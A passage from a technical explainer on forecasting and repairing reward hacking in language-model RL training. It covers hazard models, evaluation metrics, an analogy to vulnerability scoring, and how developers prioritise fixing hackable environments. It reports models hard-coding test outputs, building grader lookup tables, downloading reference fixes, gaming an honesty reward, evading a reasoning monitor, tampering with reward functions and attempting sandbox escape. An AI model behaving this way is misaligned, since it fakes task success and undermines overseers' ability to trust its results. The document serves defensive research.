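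The simulator also ranked the recipes roughly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the baseline. The recipe with the lower learning rate may have raised both correlations, since a run with almost no hacking is easy to rank last.

The ten small-model runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the 4B model at about 49 each. Deng and colleagues don't separately report the compute used to sample the untrained 4B model. The sampling took about as many rollouts as 20 average training runs at the default batch size, but it needed no weight updates, and they could reuse the results for every recipe.

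The most practical use of the forecast so far is choosing the order of training problems. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained the model on them. Onset, the point at which hacks made up half of the rollouts, came 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orders. Accuracy before onset, counting only correct answers without hacks, was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

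The delay is impressive, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to the simulator. Its designers had already tried to make every candidate delay hacking, and they don't report real runs of the candidates the simulator rejected. The ordinary orders also included easiest-first, which led to an earlier onset than many of the others. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. Close to half of the rollouts could also be hacks just before onset, so a run with a later onset isn't necessarily clean.

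### From whole runs to first hacks

SimHack can also rank problems by how strongly a hack on each one raises hacking on the others through $b_t$. Deng and colleagues did this for the exercises with visible examples. The top two were the grid-colouring exercise with its hard-coded answers and the copy-and-paste exercise where the program returns n. The third was an exercise about joining strings into a loop, where the program reversed every string and joined the results. Frequency alone wouldn't have identified such behaviour, because obvious hard-coding is at first less common than ordinary wrong programs that pass the examples, and only later overtakes them.

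They report no test in which they removed the top-ranked problems and trained again, so nobody knows whether these problems start the spread. The fitted influences are only observational estimates. SimHack has no separate term for general drift in the policy, so the fit has to attribute drift to the hacks and correct answers in the batches. The order of problems may also make the influences hard to separate. For each model, all ten runs with visible examples used one recipe, apparently with a single random order. If that order stayed the same on every pass, the same 16 problems always shared a batch, and only chance differences in their rollouts could show which of them had the influence. A fair test would remove the top ten problems in some runs and ten equally hackable problems with low influence in others, using several seeds for each.

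The published results also cover only one loophole at a time, so the influences describe how one kind of hack spreads between problems. They provide little evidence on whether learning to overwrite tests makes a model more likely to hard-code answers, and EleutherAI's comparison suggests that this effect could differ between GPT-OSS and Qwen 3. SimHack also can't forecast a new problem, because a problem has no sender or receiver list until it has appeared in the runs used for fitting.

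Deng and colleagues evaluated only the onset for a whole run, but the simulator can also forecast first hacks on individual problems. It draws rollouts for each problem at each visit, so every simulated run has a first-hack time for every problem that gets hacked. At step 100 of a real run, an engineer could update the probabilities using the batches so far, then simulate the next 62 steps a thousand times. If a given unhacked problem had its first hack in 140 of those simulations, the forecast chance of a hack within those steps would be 14%. The labels would need some cleaning first, because in the set where the model can write its own test function, they count a rigged function as a hack even when the attempt fails to earn the reward. Some simulated first hacks would then come before the first rewarded one.

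## Testing whether the forecasts are good enough to use

A hazard model can fit the data it was built on well and still rank new problems badly. Engineers should test its forecasts on hacks that weren't used to fit it, and compare them with the forecasts of simpler rules, before using them to schedule repairs. A proportional-hazards check can't replace this test because it checks an assumption of the model, not the accuracy of its forecasts.

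### Choosing what to hold out

The right test of the forecasts depends on how the engineer's next run will differ from earlier ones. It may differ only in its random seed, or it may include new problems, a new verifier or a new model.

| The next run has | Hold out | The fit may still use |
|---|---|---|
| A new seed and the same problems | Whole runs | The same problems in other runs |
| New problems under known verifiers | Some problems, in every run | Other problems with the same verifiers |
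| A new verifier | All problems under some verifiers, plus any verifiers copied from the same template | All other verifiers |
| A new model | Every run of one model | Runs of the other models |

The usual shortcut is to put a random fifth of the problems in the test set. In a set like EleutherAI's, with about 46 problems per verifier, this leaves about 37 of each verifier's problems for fitting. If one verifier is easy to fool, the hazard model can learn that from the 37 and then rank the other nine correctly. This is a fair test if the next run has the same verifiers, but it gives no evidence about how the model would do on a new verifier, because problems with the same loophole are in both the fitting data and the test set. Splitting the table's rows at random is worse, since it could put problem D's first and third visits in the fitting data and its second in the test set.

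Li and colleagues modelled when language models abandon a correct answer under pressure, and held out a fifth of their conversations for testing. They balanced the split so that all nine language models appeared in both parts, and all nine had answered the same questions. Their scores are therefore evidence about further conversations with those models, but not about a tenth model. Deng and colleagues tested SimHack more stringently by fitting it to a small model and forecasting runs of a larger one, although both models trained on the same problems.

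### Recording the forecast before the outcome

At the landmark, before looking at any later hacks, the engineer should save the ranking and the probabilities, along with the forecast window, the definition of a first hack, and the number of problems the team has time to check. Choosing these settings afterwards makes it easy to make the forecasts look better than they are. In the ten-problem record, the forecast after visit 2 ranked E first. With a window of one visit, checking only E catches none of the hacks, because the model hacked only D at visit 3. With a window of two or three visits, it catches one of two.

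If the run has finished, the engineer can rebuild the forecast from what the team knew at the landmark, leaving out any hacks that reviewers confirmed later.

Repairs can also spoil the test. If engineers fix the top-ranked problems during the run, the model can't hack them, and correct warnings will look like false alarms. The simplest solution is to make no repairs based on the forecast during a test run. If that's too risky, the engineers can leave a random share of the top-ranked problems unrepaired and use those for the test.

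### Measuring the ranking

Concordance is the share of comparable pairs that the forecasts rank correctly. A pair is comparable if the record shows which of its two problems the model hacked first, even if it never hacked the other. Suppose the engineer ranks the ten problems only by whether their tests are visible, treating those with visible tests as riskier. Each row below compares one hacked problem with every problem that the model hacked later or had still not hacked at that visit.

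| Hacked problem | Comparable pairs | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **32** | **19** | **12** | **1** |

B and C don't form a comparable pair, because the model hacked both at visit 2. Engineers withdrew J before visit 3, so it is comparable with A, B and C but not with D or E. A pair tied on the feature counts as half, so the concordance is (19 + 6)/32 = 25/32, or 0.78, compared with an average of 0.5 for random guessing.

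This concordance of 0.78 is very weak evidence because it is in-sample, calculated from the same five hacks that suggested the feature. If we chose at random which five problems had visible tests, 14 of the 252 possible choices (5.6%) would do at least as well in one direction or the other. An engineer who tried ten unrelated features of this kind would have about a 44% chance of finding at least one that good. If the hack on D was a false alarm, the concordance would rise to 0.86. The later visits provide a fairer test of the ranking saved after visit 2. It scores 6 out of 9 comparable pairs there, or 0.67, but those visits include only two hacks.

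Concordance also weights all comparable pairs equally, so ordering two problems hacked at steps 380 and 390 counts as much as separating a problem hacked at step 20 from one that the model never hacks. Time-dependent AUC fits the engineer's question better. It is the chance that a problem hacked within the window has a higher score than one still unhacked at the window's end, counting each tie as half. For the three visits after the landmark, D and E are the hacked problems and F, G, H and I are the others. E outranks all four and D ties with all four, so the AUC is 6/8, or 0.75.

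A forecast with a high AUC can still give an engineer a poor list of problems to check. If the model hacks 10 of 1,000 problems in the window and the AUC is 0.90, the average hacked problem has 99 safe ones ranked above it. Someone with time to check 20 problems might find no hacks. The AUC also depends on which safe problems are used for comparison. EleutherAI's AUC was perfect, but most of its negatives came from models that had never trained on exploits.

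### Measuring the probabilities

A ranking can be perfect even when all the probabilities are ten times too high. The Brier score measures the error in the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a hack within the window and 0 otherwise, so lower is better.

After visit 2, the forecast gave E a 49% chance of a hack within three visits and each of the other five a 14% chance. The model hacked D and E, which gives

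$$\frac{(1-0.49)^2+(1-0.14)^2+4\times 0.14^2}{6}\approx 0.18.$$

The same calculation without the visible-tests feature gives every problem a 35% chance and scores 0.22. The feature helped a little, but with only two hacks, the result could easily have been the opposite.

A problem withdrawn during the window has no known outcome, and scoring it as unhacked would reward forecasts that are too low. The standard remedy is to drop it and give more weight to the problems that stayed:

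$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i \omega_i\,(y_i-\pi_i)^2,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{1}{G_i}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the forecast, $y_i$ is the outcome, and $G_i$ is the estimated chance that a problem would remain in the pool long enough for its outcome to be known. Withdrawn problems get a weight of zero. For a forecast made before training and covering all five visits, A, B and C would each have a weight of 1, because nobody had withdrawn anything before the model hacked them. Seven problems were still unhacked after visit 2 and engineers withdrew one of them, J, so D to I would each have a weight of 7/6. The weights add up to ten, because the extra 1/6 on each of those six problems makes up for J's weight of zero.

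These weights correct the score only if withdrawal was unrelated to the risk of a hack, or depended only on recorded features that the estimate of $G_i$ accounts for. If the forecast is for the run as planned, a problem retired because the model solved it should be scored as not hacked (0).

A Brier score is hard to interpret alone. If the model hacks 2% of problems, a forecast of 2% for every problem scores about 0.02. That sounds excellent, but the forecast doesn't help in choosing which problems to check. The score also combines two qualities: how well the forecasts separate risky problems from safe ones, and how closely the probabilities match the actual hack rates.

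Calibration concerns only whether the forecasts are the right size. The engineer groups problems with similar forecasts and checks whether the model hacks about 10% of those with a 10% forecast. A cruder check compares the sum of all the forecasts with the number of hacks. After visit 2, the forecasts for the ten-problem data add up to 1.2 hacks, and the model made two. With real data, the engineer should make this comparison over several runs. The problems in a run share a policy, so one run with twice the expected number of hacks doesn't prove that the forecasts are too low.

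### The top of the list

Top-k capture is the measure closest to the engineer's decision. It is the share of all later-hacked problems that rank among the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of problems the team can check. Checking only E after visit 2 catches one of the two later-hacked problems, or 50%. A random choice from the six remaining problems would catch 17% on average. For a second check, the engineer would have to pick among five tied problems, so the expected capture would be 60%, compared with 33% for two random choices. Capture doesn't measure how early the warning comes, so the engineer should also report the number of steps between the forecast and each hack it caught.

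Random order is the easiest baseline to beat. The other three are the initial hack rate alone, a static audit score alone, and the verifier family alone. If the hazard model does no better than the initial hack rate, the engineer can skip the regression. Comparing it with the static audit score shows whether watching training adds anything to inspecting the verifiers in advance. The verifier-family baseline ranks each problem by the share of its verifier's other problems that the model being trained has hacked so far. If this does as well as the hazard model, the hazard model has probably learned little beyond which verifiers are weak. On a new verifier, the verifier-family baseline has no history and ranks every problem equally, so the audit score is the stronger baseline.

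A baseline can change how impressive a result looks. Li and colleagues turned one of their survival models into a monitor that warns when a conversation is likely to go wrong within two turns. On their test set, it warned of 76% of the 88 failures and gave false alerts in 19% of the 52 conversations that stayed consistent. A simple threshold on how far the user's messages had shifted warned of 62% of the failures, with false alerts in 32% of the consistent conversations. The survival model gave fewer false alerts and warned of more failures, but only about 12 more of the 88.

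The engineer should test all the methods on the same problems, with the same window and $k$. To judge whether a gain is more than luck, the engineer can recalculate it a thousand times, each time resampling whole verifiers with replacement and keeping all the problems under each one. Resampling individual problems would make the result look more certain than it is.

### How many hacks a test needs

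The ten-problem record contains 544 rollouts but only five first hacks. More rollouts help mainly by producing more hacks. If every rollout were clean, the engineer would have no hacked problems to rank, no matter how many rollouts there were.

If half the problems have a feature that doubles the hazard, then by standard formulas an engineer needs roughly 65 first hacks for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. If the feature raises the hazard by only 50%, the engineer needs about 190. These numbers assume that the problems are independent. The test set also needs many hacks. Catching 6 out of 10 problems that are later hacked is compatible with a true capture rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, while catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%.

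For a feature of the verifier, such as whether the model can edit its scoring code, the number of verifiers sets a limit. Suppose 26 verifiers divide equally on the feature, and their log hacking rates also vary for unknown reasons with a standard deviation of 1. (About one in six would then have at least 2.7 times the typical rate.) Even with endless problems and rollouts, the standard error of the log ratio between the two halves can't fall below

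$$\sqrt{\frac1{13}+\frac1{13}}\approx 0.39.$$

An estimated doubling of the rate would have a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.3, so the feature might have no effect. With 104 verifiers, the interval would run from 1.4 to 2.9.

Simulation gives a better answer because it can include the details of the planned study. The engineer starts with the real list of problems, verifiers and scheduled visits. They then set a hazard for each problem by choosing the effects of the features, the differences between verifiers, and how strongly earlier hacks spread to other problems. They draw first-hack times from these hazards, add withdrawals and label errors, and run the whole planned test, including the baselines. They repeat this a thousand times and count how often the test detects the improvement they built in. They should also simulate a useless feature and count how often it passes. If the test is too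 weak, they can try more verifiers, problems or seeds in the simulation before paying for any training.

### When a good score misleads

The easiest failure to find is a model that ranks well but is poorly calibrated. Li and colleagues' basic Cox model ranked new conversations well, with a concordance of 0.86, but its Brier score worsened from 0.12 in the first round to 0.31 in the third and 0.45 in the eighth. A forecast of 50% for every conversation would score 0.25, so the model's probabilities were worse than a constant guess from the third round onwards. An engineer could still use such a model to decide what to check first, but not to estimate how many hacks to expect. Recalibrating the probabilities may help, provided the engineer uses data outside the final test.

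A second warning sign is that the hazard model beats its baselines on a random split but not when whole verifiers are held out. In that case it has probably memorised which verifiers are weak, though the engineer can still use it in runs with the same verifiers. The engineer should also repeat the test leaving out one verifier at a time, because a single verifier with 46 early hacks could produce the entire gain.

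Label errors can also make a forecast look accurate. The judge is more likely to wrongly flag a first hack on a problem with more visits, so a model given the training schedule could predict these false hacks well by ranking the most-visited problems highest. The engineer should therefore add a baseline that uses only the number of scheduled rollouts, and recalculate every score using only hacks that a person has confirmed. If the forecast's advantage over the baselines disappears after recalculation, the model was predicting the judge's mistakes.

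### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

Software security already uses forecasts like these. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for each published software vulnerability, the probability that someone will be seen trying to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new scores every day. Companies can fix only a small part of their open vulnerabilities each month, so, much like the engineer, they have to choose which to fix first.

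The first version of EPSS forecast a year ahead. Practitioners found this impractical because they were planning for the next round of patches, so the developers shortened the window to 30 days. They also considered survival analysis but, according to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, chose to predict activity within the window directly, using boosted decision trees, because this answered the defenders' question and fitted the data best. An engineer should likewise test the hazard model against other models, including a plain classifier for the forecast window.

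In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) tested the third version on about 192,000 vulnerabilities. They trained it on data up to the end of October 2022, scored every vulnerability as it stood on 1 December, and compared the scores with the attacks recorded over the next 30 days. They reported three measures. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that a company would fix if it followed a given rule. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the company would fix, which is the same idea as top-k capture. Efficiency is the share of the company's fixes that would go to exploited vulnerabilities.

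The main alternative was CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10 that many companies use to set priorities. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* reports a similar comparison for October 2023, and *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which now maintains the model, reports one for the fourth version.

| Test | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | EPSS of 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
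| December 2022, equal effort | EPSS | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| December 2022, equal effort | CVSS of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| October 2023 | EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| October 2023 | CVSS of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| Version 4, about equal coverage | EPSS | 6% | About 75% | 47% |
| Version 4, about equal coverage | CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |

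The comparisons of EPSS with CVSS at equal effort or equal coverage are the most informative. At equal effort, EPSS covered almost three times as many exploited vulnerabilities as CVSS. The 36% cut-off is a less strict test, because Jacobs and colleagues seem to have chosen it for its balance of coverage and efficiency on the same December data they used for the test.

Jacobs and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.0162 and call it very low. About 4% of the vulnerabilities were exploited that month, so a constant forecast of 4% would have scored about 0.04. EPSS had less than half that error, and this comparison is more meaningful than the low score alone.

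The current version of EPSS is the fifth, which Empirical Security scheduled for release on 15 June 2026. Its announcement, *EPSS V5 Is Here*, reports a score of 0.633 for ranking exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing. It gives no coverage or efficiency figures. The third version scored 0.779 on what appears to be the same measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, but this doesn't mean that EPSS has got worse, because the measure depends on how common exploitation is in the test data and on which attacks count.

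The probabilities also depend on what counts as an attack. The fourth version of EPSS added malware attacks to its records, and the effort needed at a given cut-off changed. Empirical Security's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage* attributes the change mainly to the new data. Similarly, an engineer who changes the definition of a first hack should expect to recalibrate the forecasts.

The analogy with EPSS is weakest for first events. EPSS predicts any exploitation in the next 30 days, including repeat attacks on vulnerabilities that attackers have used for years. Jacobs and colleagues separated vulnerabilities into different folds when tuning the model, but they trained the final version on all of them. Some of its success in December could therefore come from vulnerabilities whose earlier attacks were in its training data. A first-hack forecast cannot benefit from repeat attacks in this way, because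 each problem leaves the record after its first hack.

In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) independently tested EPSS in a way that is closer to first-hack forecasting. They studied 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and checked how the known exploited ones had scored before they were added to a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities. Fewer than 20% of those had ever scored above 50% before being listed. In FIRST's October 2023 test, a 50% cut-off caught about 45% of exploited vulnerabilities. The samples differ, and a vulnerability may be listed long after its first attack, but the gap suggests that early warning is harder than the general tests imply.

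A correct forecast for a rare event will usually be below 50%, so Koscinski and colleagues' conclusion that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation is too strong. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* explains that no single outcome can show whether a probability was right, so the test has to use all the forecasts together. Looking only at exploited vulnerabilities shows how many had forecasts below 50%, but not whether those forecasts were too low.

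Security companies see only the attacks their sensors can recognise, so a vulnerability without recorded attacks may still be under attack. Partly for this reason, EPSS leaves recent exploitation out of its daily inputs. Mell and Spring (2025) point out in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* that its scores are therefore too low for vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. An engineer, by contrast, has a log of every rollout and can use earlier hacks on similar problems if the labels are good.

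EPSS also has far more events to learn from, with about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month by the fourth version, and its environment changes slowly. Empirical Security reports that the third version lost only a little accuracy in two years. A training run may have only a few dozen first hacks, all by one policy, and rewarding any of them can change the risk of the next within a few steps. EPSS's success is a good reason to test hazard models in the same way, but an engineer can't infer from it how accurate their own forecasts will be.

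## Deciding which environments to fix first

Even an accurate forecast ranks problems only by how likely the model is to hack them. The problem at the top may take days to repair, or a hack on it may do little damage. To decide which problem to fix first, the engineer also has to estimate how much harm a hack would do, how likely a repair is to work, and how long the repair would take.

### Harm avoided per hour

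A simple priority score combines the four estimates:

$$\text{priority}=\frac{P\times H\times R}{C}.$$

$P$ is the chance of a hack in the remaining window, $H$ is the harm if it happens, $R$ is the chance that the repair works, and $C$ is the repair time in hours. The score is the expected harm avoided per hour of repair. The units of harm are arbitrary, so only the ratios between environments' scores matter. Here are three invented environments.

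| Environment | Chance of a hack | Harm | Chance the repair works | Hours | Harm avoided | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Y | 0.20 | 5 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Z | 0.05 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The environments' order by priority is the reverse of their order by hazard. The model is twelve times as likely to hack X as to hack Z, but Z comes first because fixing it takes only half an hour.

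Harm is the hardest of the four to estimate. It depends on how many rollouts the model will spend on the environment, how far the hack spreads to other problems, and what else the model learns from it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on the last of these, in which researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The model misbehaved less before this training. The harm can evidently be large, but the researchers trained on all 80 environments together, so the experiment can't show which did the most damage. An engineer probably can't estimate harm more precisely than on a coarse scale such as 1,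 2 and 5.

The engineer should therefore check whether the order changes with other values. Y would rank above Z if its harm were 5.2 instead of 5, so those two are effectively tied. X would need about twice its estimated harm to match either. A fuller check is to halve, keep or double each of the three harms, which gives 27 combinations. Z comes first in 14 of them, Y in 8 and X in 2, and X and Z tie for first in the other 3. Starting with X would be hard to justify on these estimates.

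Ranking by score can pick the wrong repair when repairs are large compared with the time available. An engineer with four hours left who follows the score will fix Z, which avoids 0.09 units of harm but leaves too little time for Y or X. Using the four hours to fix Y would avoid 0.70. When there are only a few large repairs to choose from, it's better to compare whole sets of repairs that fit in the time available.

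The window should also start when the repair would go live. Suppose that X's 60% chance covers five visits with a constant hazard, and the repair will be ready after two of them. The chance that the first hack comes before the repair is 31%, and the chance that it comes afterwards is 29%. Using 0.29 for $P$ cuts X's score to about 0.04. (A late repair would still prevent repeated hacks, so the true value lies somewhere between the two scores.)

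### Problems that share a flaw

When one repair fixes many problems, the engineer should score them together by adding up their expected harms:

$$\text{priority}_v=\frac{R_v\sum_{i\in v}P_iH_i}{C_v},$$

where $v$ is the group of problems that the repair would fix. Suppose a verifier scores 46 problems, each with a 3% chance of a hack and a harm of 1, and that fixing it would take eight hours with an 80% chance of success. The expected harm is 46 × 0.03, or 1.38, and the priority is 1.38 × 0.8/8, or 0.138. This is well above X's 0.09, although the model is twenty times as likely to hack X as any one of the 46. Scored separately, each of them would get 0.003 and sit at the bottom of the list.

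The sum gives the correct expected number of hacked problems even if hacks tend to occur together. But if most of the harm comes with the first hack, which might teach the model an exploit that it then uses everywhere, the engineer needs the chance of at least one hack among the 46 problems. This chance is 75% if the hacks are independent but only 3% if they always occur together. Simulating from a hazard model with a verifier effect would give an answer between the two.

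The group can include environments with different verifiers. *Avalon-M1* describes a run in which 48 environments adopted a single change to their shared software kit, which stopped them from grading repeat submissions after a session had ended.

### Repair, withdrawal and cheaper responses

Instead of repairing an environment that is likely to be hacked, the engineer could withdraw the problem, move it later in the run, or leave it in place and give confirmed hacks no reward.

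Withdrawal takes minutes and can't fail, so it would always score best if the score counted only harm and hours. But it also loses the honest training that the problem would have provided. For Y, withdrawal avoids the full expected harm of 1.0 units, compared with 0.7 for repair. Ignoring the hours, withdrawal is therefore better only if the honest training on Y is worth less than 0.3 units.

Reordering the training problems takes some simulation time and keeps all of them in the run. The orders that Deng and colleagues chose with SimHack roughly doubled the time before hacks made up half of the rollouts. But reordering doesn't remove the loophole, so the delay helps only if the run ends or someone fixes the loophole before the model finds it.

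Zeroing the reward of confirmed hacks changes what the model learns from them. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight, the verifier accepts only one hack and one honest answer, so each gets an advantage of about 1.6. If the engineer zeroes the hack's reward, the honest answer gets 2.5 and the hack gets −0.35. If the hack was the only accepted rollout, all eight rewards become zero and the group has no effect on the update. This method requires a detector to check accepted rollouts for the rest of the run. Any hack it misses still gets full reward, and any honest answer it wrongly flags gets none.

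Lu, Mao and colleagues compared several of these responses using the same detector in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of honest and hacking solutions, then trained it for 160 steps on 256 code repositories with eight kinds of exploitable set-up. They then gave the model eight attempts at each of 120 new tasks with unrepaired flaws.

| Response to a detected hack | Hacks in training | Hacks on new tasks | New tasks solved honestly at least once |
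|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Withdraw the task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Zero the rollout's reward | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Leave the rollout out of the update | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Repair it and similar environments | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

Withdrawing tasks was worse than not responding at all, since hacking began at step 57 instead of step 72. The rule removed a task after a single flagged rollout, and by step 55 it had removed 251 of the 256. The model was left with five tasks, where the detector was presumably missing its hacks. Withdrawing a few dangerous problems shouldn't have this effect. The danger comes from an automatic rule that empties the pool, especially of hard problems, where Lu and colleagues argue that hacks beat honest attempts earliest.

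Zeroing rewards stopped nearly all the hacks, but only because the detector examined what the code did. In another run, Lu and colleagues zeroed rewards when a language model monitor, which also read the policy's reasoning, flagged a hack. In that run, 39.6% of rollouts were hacks, and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1% of them. When the same monitor was given only the code, with the comments removed, the share of hacks fell to 0.25%.

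The model trained with repairs to similar environments solved the most new tasks. It solved 46.7%, compared with 38.3% for zeroing (p = 0.015), and it also did better than leaving rollouts out (p = 0.043). These p-values account only for variation between tasks. Each method seems to have had just one training run, so a different seed might close the smaller gaps.

The repairs also took unusually little engineering work. A language model wrote them from a list of seven kinds of patch, and software applied a patch only if the task's specification was intact, the exploit failed, and known good solutions passed. An engineer would still need to repair any environment whose flaw doesn't fit one of the seven kinds.

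If a hack has already spread, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. After the rollback, the team still had to change the environments to stop the model from learning the same habits again.

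Another approach is to correct the training updates instead of repairing the verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a correction from audits that label some responses as right or wrong. The correction reduced hacks and raised correctness in contextual bandits, a simplified setting where each attempt is a single choice. It needs new labels throughout training, while a successful repair needs them only once.

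### How often a repair works

Engineers could easily overestimate the chance that a repair will work. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for 11 coding tasks, eight of which were truly hackable. Each test was meant to reject a known exploit. Rajan first ran the tests on the gold patch (the developers' own fix), and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on it. One of the faulty tests had a wrong import path, and another asserted the opposite of what the function's documentation said. Adding such tests to an environment would have made it reject honest solutions.

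A language model could not reliably judge whether a repair had worked. In a run without the gold-patch test, the judge rated seven of the eight hackable tasks as safe from the known exploits, but running the tests confirmed only one. With the gold-patch test, it rated five as repaired and running the tests confirmed two, though a file mix-up meant that most of the tests in that run used the wrong exploits. Eight tasks are too few for a precise success rate, but they are enough to show that a repair should count as finished only after someone has run it against both the exploit and a correct solution.

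Rajan later had much more success with a larger set of 324 wrong patches from a coding agent's training data. For 290 of them, the pipeline produced a test that the correct patch passed and the wrong one failed. This is an easier target, because each test has to reject only one known patch, whereas a task had to withstand every known exploit to be included in the earlier count. Even if the pipeline blocks 90% of known hacks, the chance that the model finds no others could be much lower.

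In the *Avalon-M1* run, agents found ways around some of the repairs. For one set of coding tasks, the team removed later commits from the repository's history, where agents had been finding the official fix. In a later audit, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. These sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler, and the grader changed variable names and spacing in its test programs so that agents couldn't memorize the outputs. One agent built a lookup table that ignored names and spacing and matched all 518 altered programs. Rewriting the programs more thoroughly made the table fail on 98.6% of them, but *Avalon-M1* concludes that the only complete fix is to generate new programs for every build.

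The largest published repair effort is a revision of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89. Its 23 engineers seem to have spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that an audit had flagged, or about two hours per task, and a later review edited 340 others. Dividing the hours by all 480 repaired or discarded tasks gives about 50 minutes each, which is probably too low.

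Neither figure is a good estimate of how long it takes to close a loophole, because most of the repairs fixed the opposite problem, in which the benchmark rejected honest solutions. Thirty-four tasks had tests that were too weak, and Dan and colleagues discarded 33 of them because their engineers didn't write new tests. To check an edit to a task's instructions, they had a second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task, solve the new version from its text alone. This check can confirm that the tests accept an honest solution, but it can't show whether they would also accept a dishonest one.

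Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks and found 23 hackable. One successful patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair work better than a single pass. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) argues that engineers should search for remaining weaknesses after each repair and check that legitimate solutions still pass. According to Rajan, its method reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking a set of terminal tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%. An engineer might reasonably assume that a first repair has a low chance of success, and that several rounds have a higher chance but take more hours. If these estimated chances are all too high by the same factor, the order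 of repairs won't change, but repairing an environment will look better than it should compared with withdrawing it.

### How developers have chosen what to fix

*Avalon-M1* mostly worked from hacks that had already happened. Every one to three days, its team extracted records of 10,000 to 100,000 recent training sessions across 147 environments. They searched these records for warning signs such as reading the grader's files or downloading from code-hosting sites. They also rebuilt the submissions from the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment to see what the submissions actually did.

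A large cluster of sessions with the same score was another useful sign. In an environment where agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input earned that score, which was 75% of the best honest result. This kind of flaw is easy to find before training, because an engineer can submit an empty or constant answer and see whether it scores close to zero.

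Some of the team's 305 fixes were for problems other than reward hacks. The team fixed faults that killed sessions in 49 environments, and broken or wrongly graded tasks in 34. The most common hackable flaw, in 60 environments, was feedback that leaked part of the reference answer.

Xiaomi did more of the work before training. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), it had a "hack agent" attack the environments, fixed the flaws the agent exploited, and repeated this until the agent could no longer hack any of them. Xiaomi kept auditing during training because the policy might find shortcuts that the hack agent had missed. For many of the coding tasks, a grading agent also compared the rollouts in each group and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero.

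Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training, which is a good result. But each step had about 25,000 trajectories, so a share just under 2% would still be about 500 hacks per step. The 2% figure also excludes any hacks that the graders failed to confirm. Grading took 12.7% of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement-learning budget, or about $330,000. Only part of this went to catching hacks, because the graders also judged the quality of honest solutions.

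By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to rule on each flagged one. Hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than staff could fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems including broken tasks and hacks, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. Some reviewers had wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The hours in the priority score should therefore include the time to confirm a flaw as well as the time to fix it.

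None of the three developers describes using a forecast to choose repairs. They attacked environments in advance, watched for hacks in the rollouts, or did both. A forecast would have been most useful to Anthropic, which had a longer queue than its staff could handle and had to decide what to review first. It would be much less useful to a team that can fix every flaw within a few days of finding it.

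### Repairs that bias the next forecast

Repairing problems based on a forecast changes the data for the next forecast. When engineers repair a problem before the model hacks it, the record of the original version is censored at the time of the repair. If they start with the problems most likely to be hacked, the problems left in the data are less likely to be hacked than the original pool, and a statistical model fitted to them will underestimate the risk.

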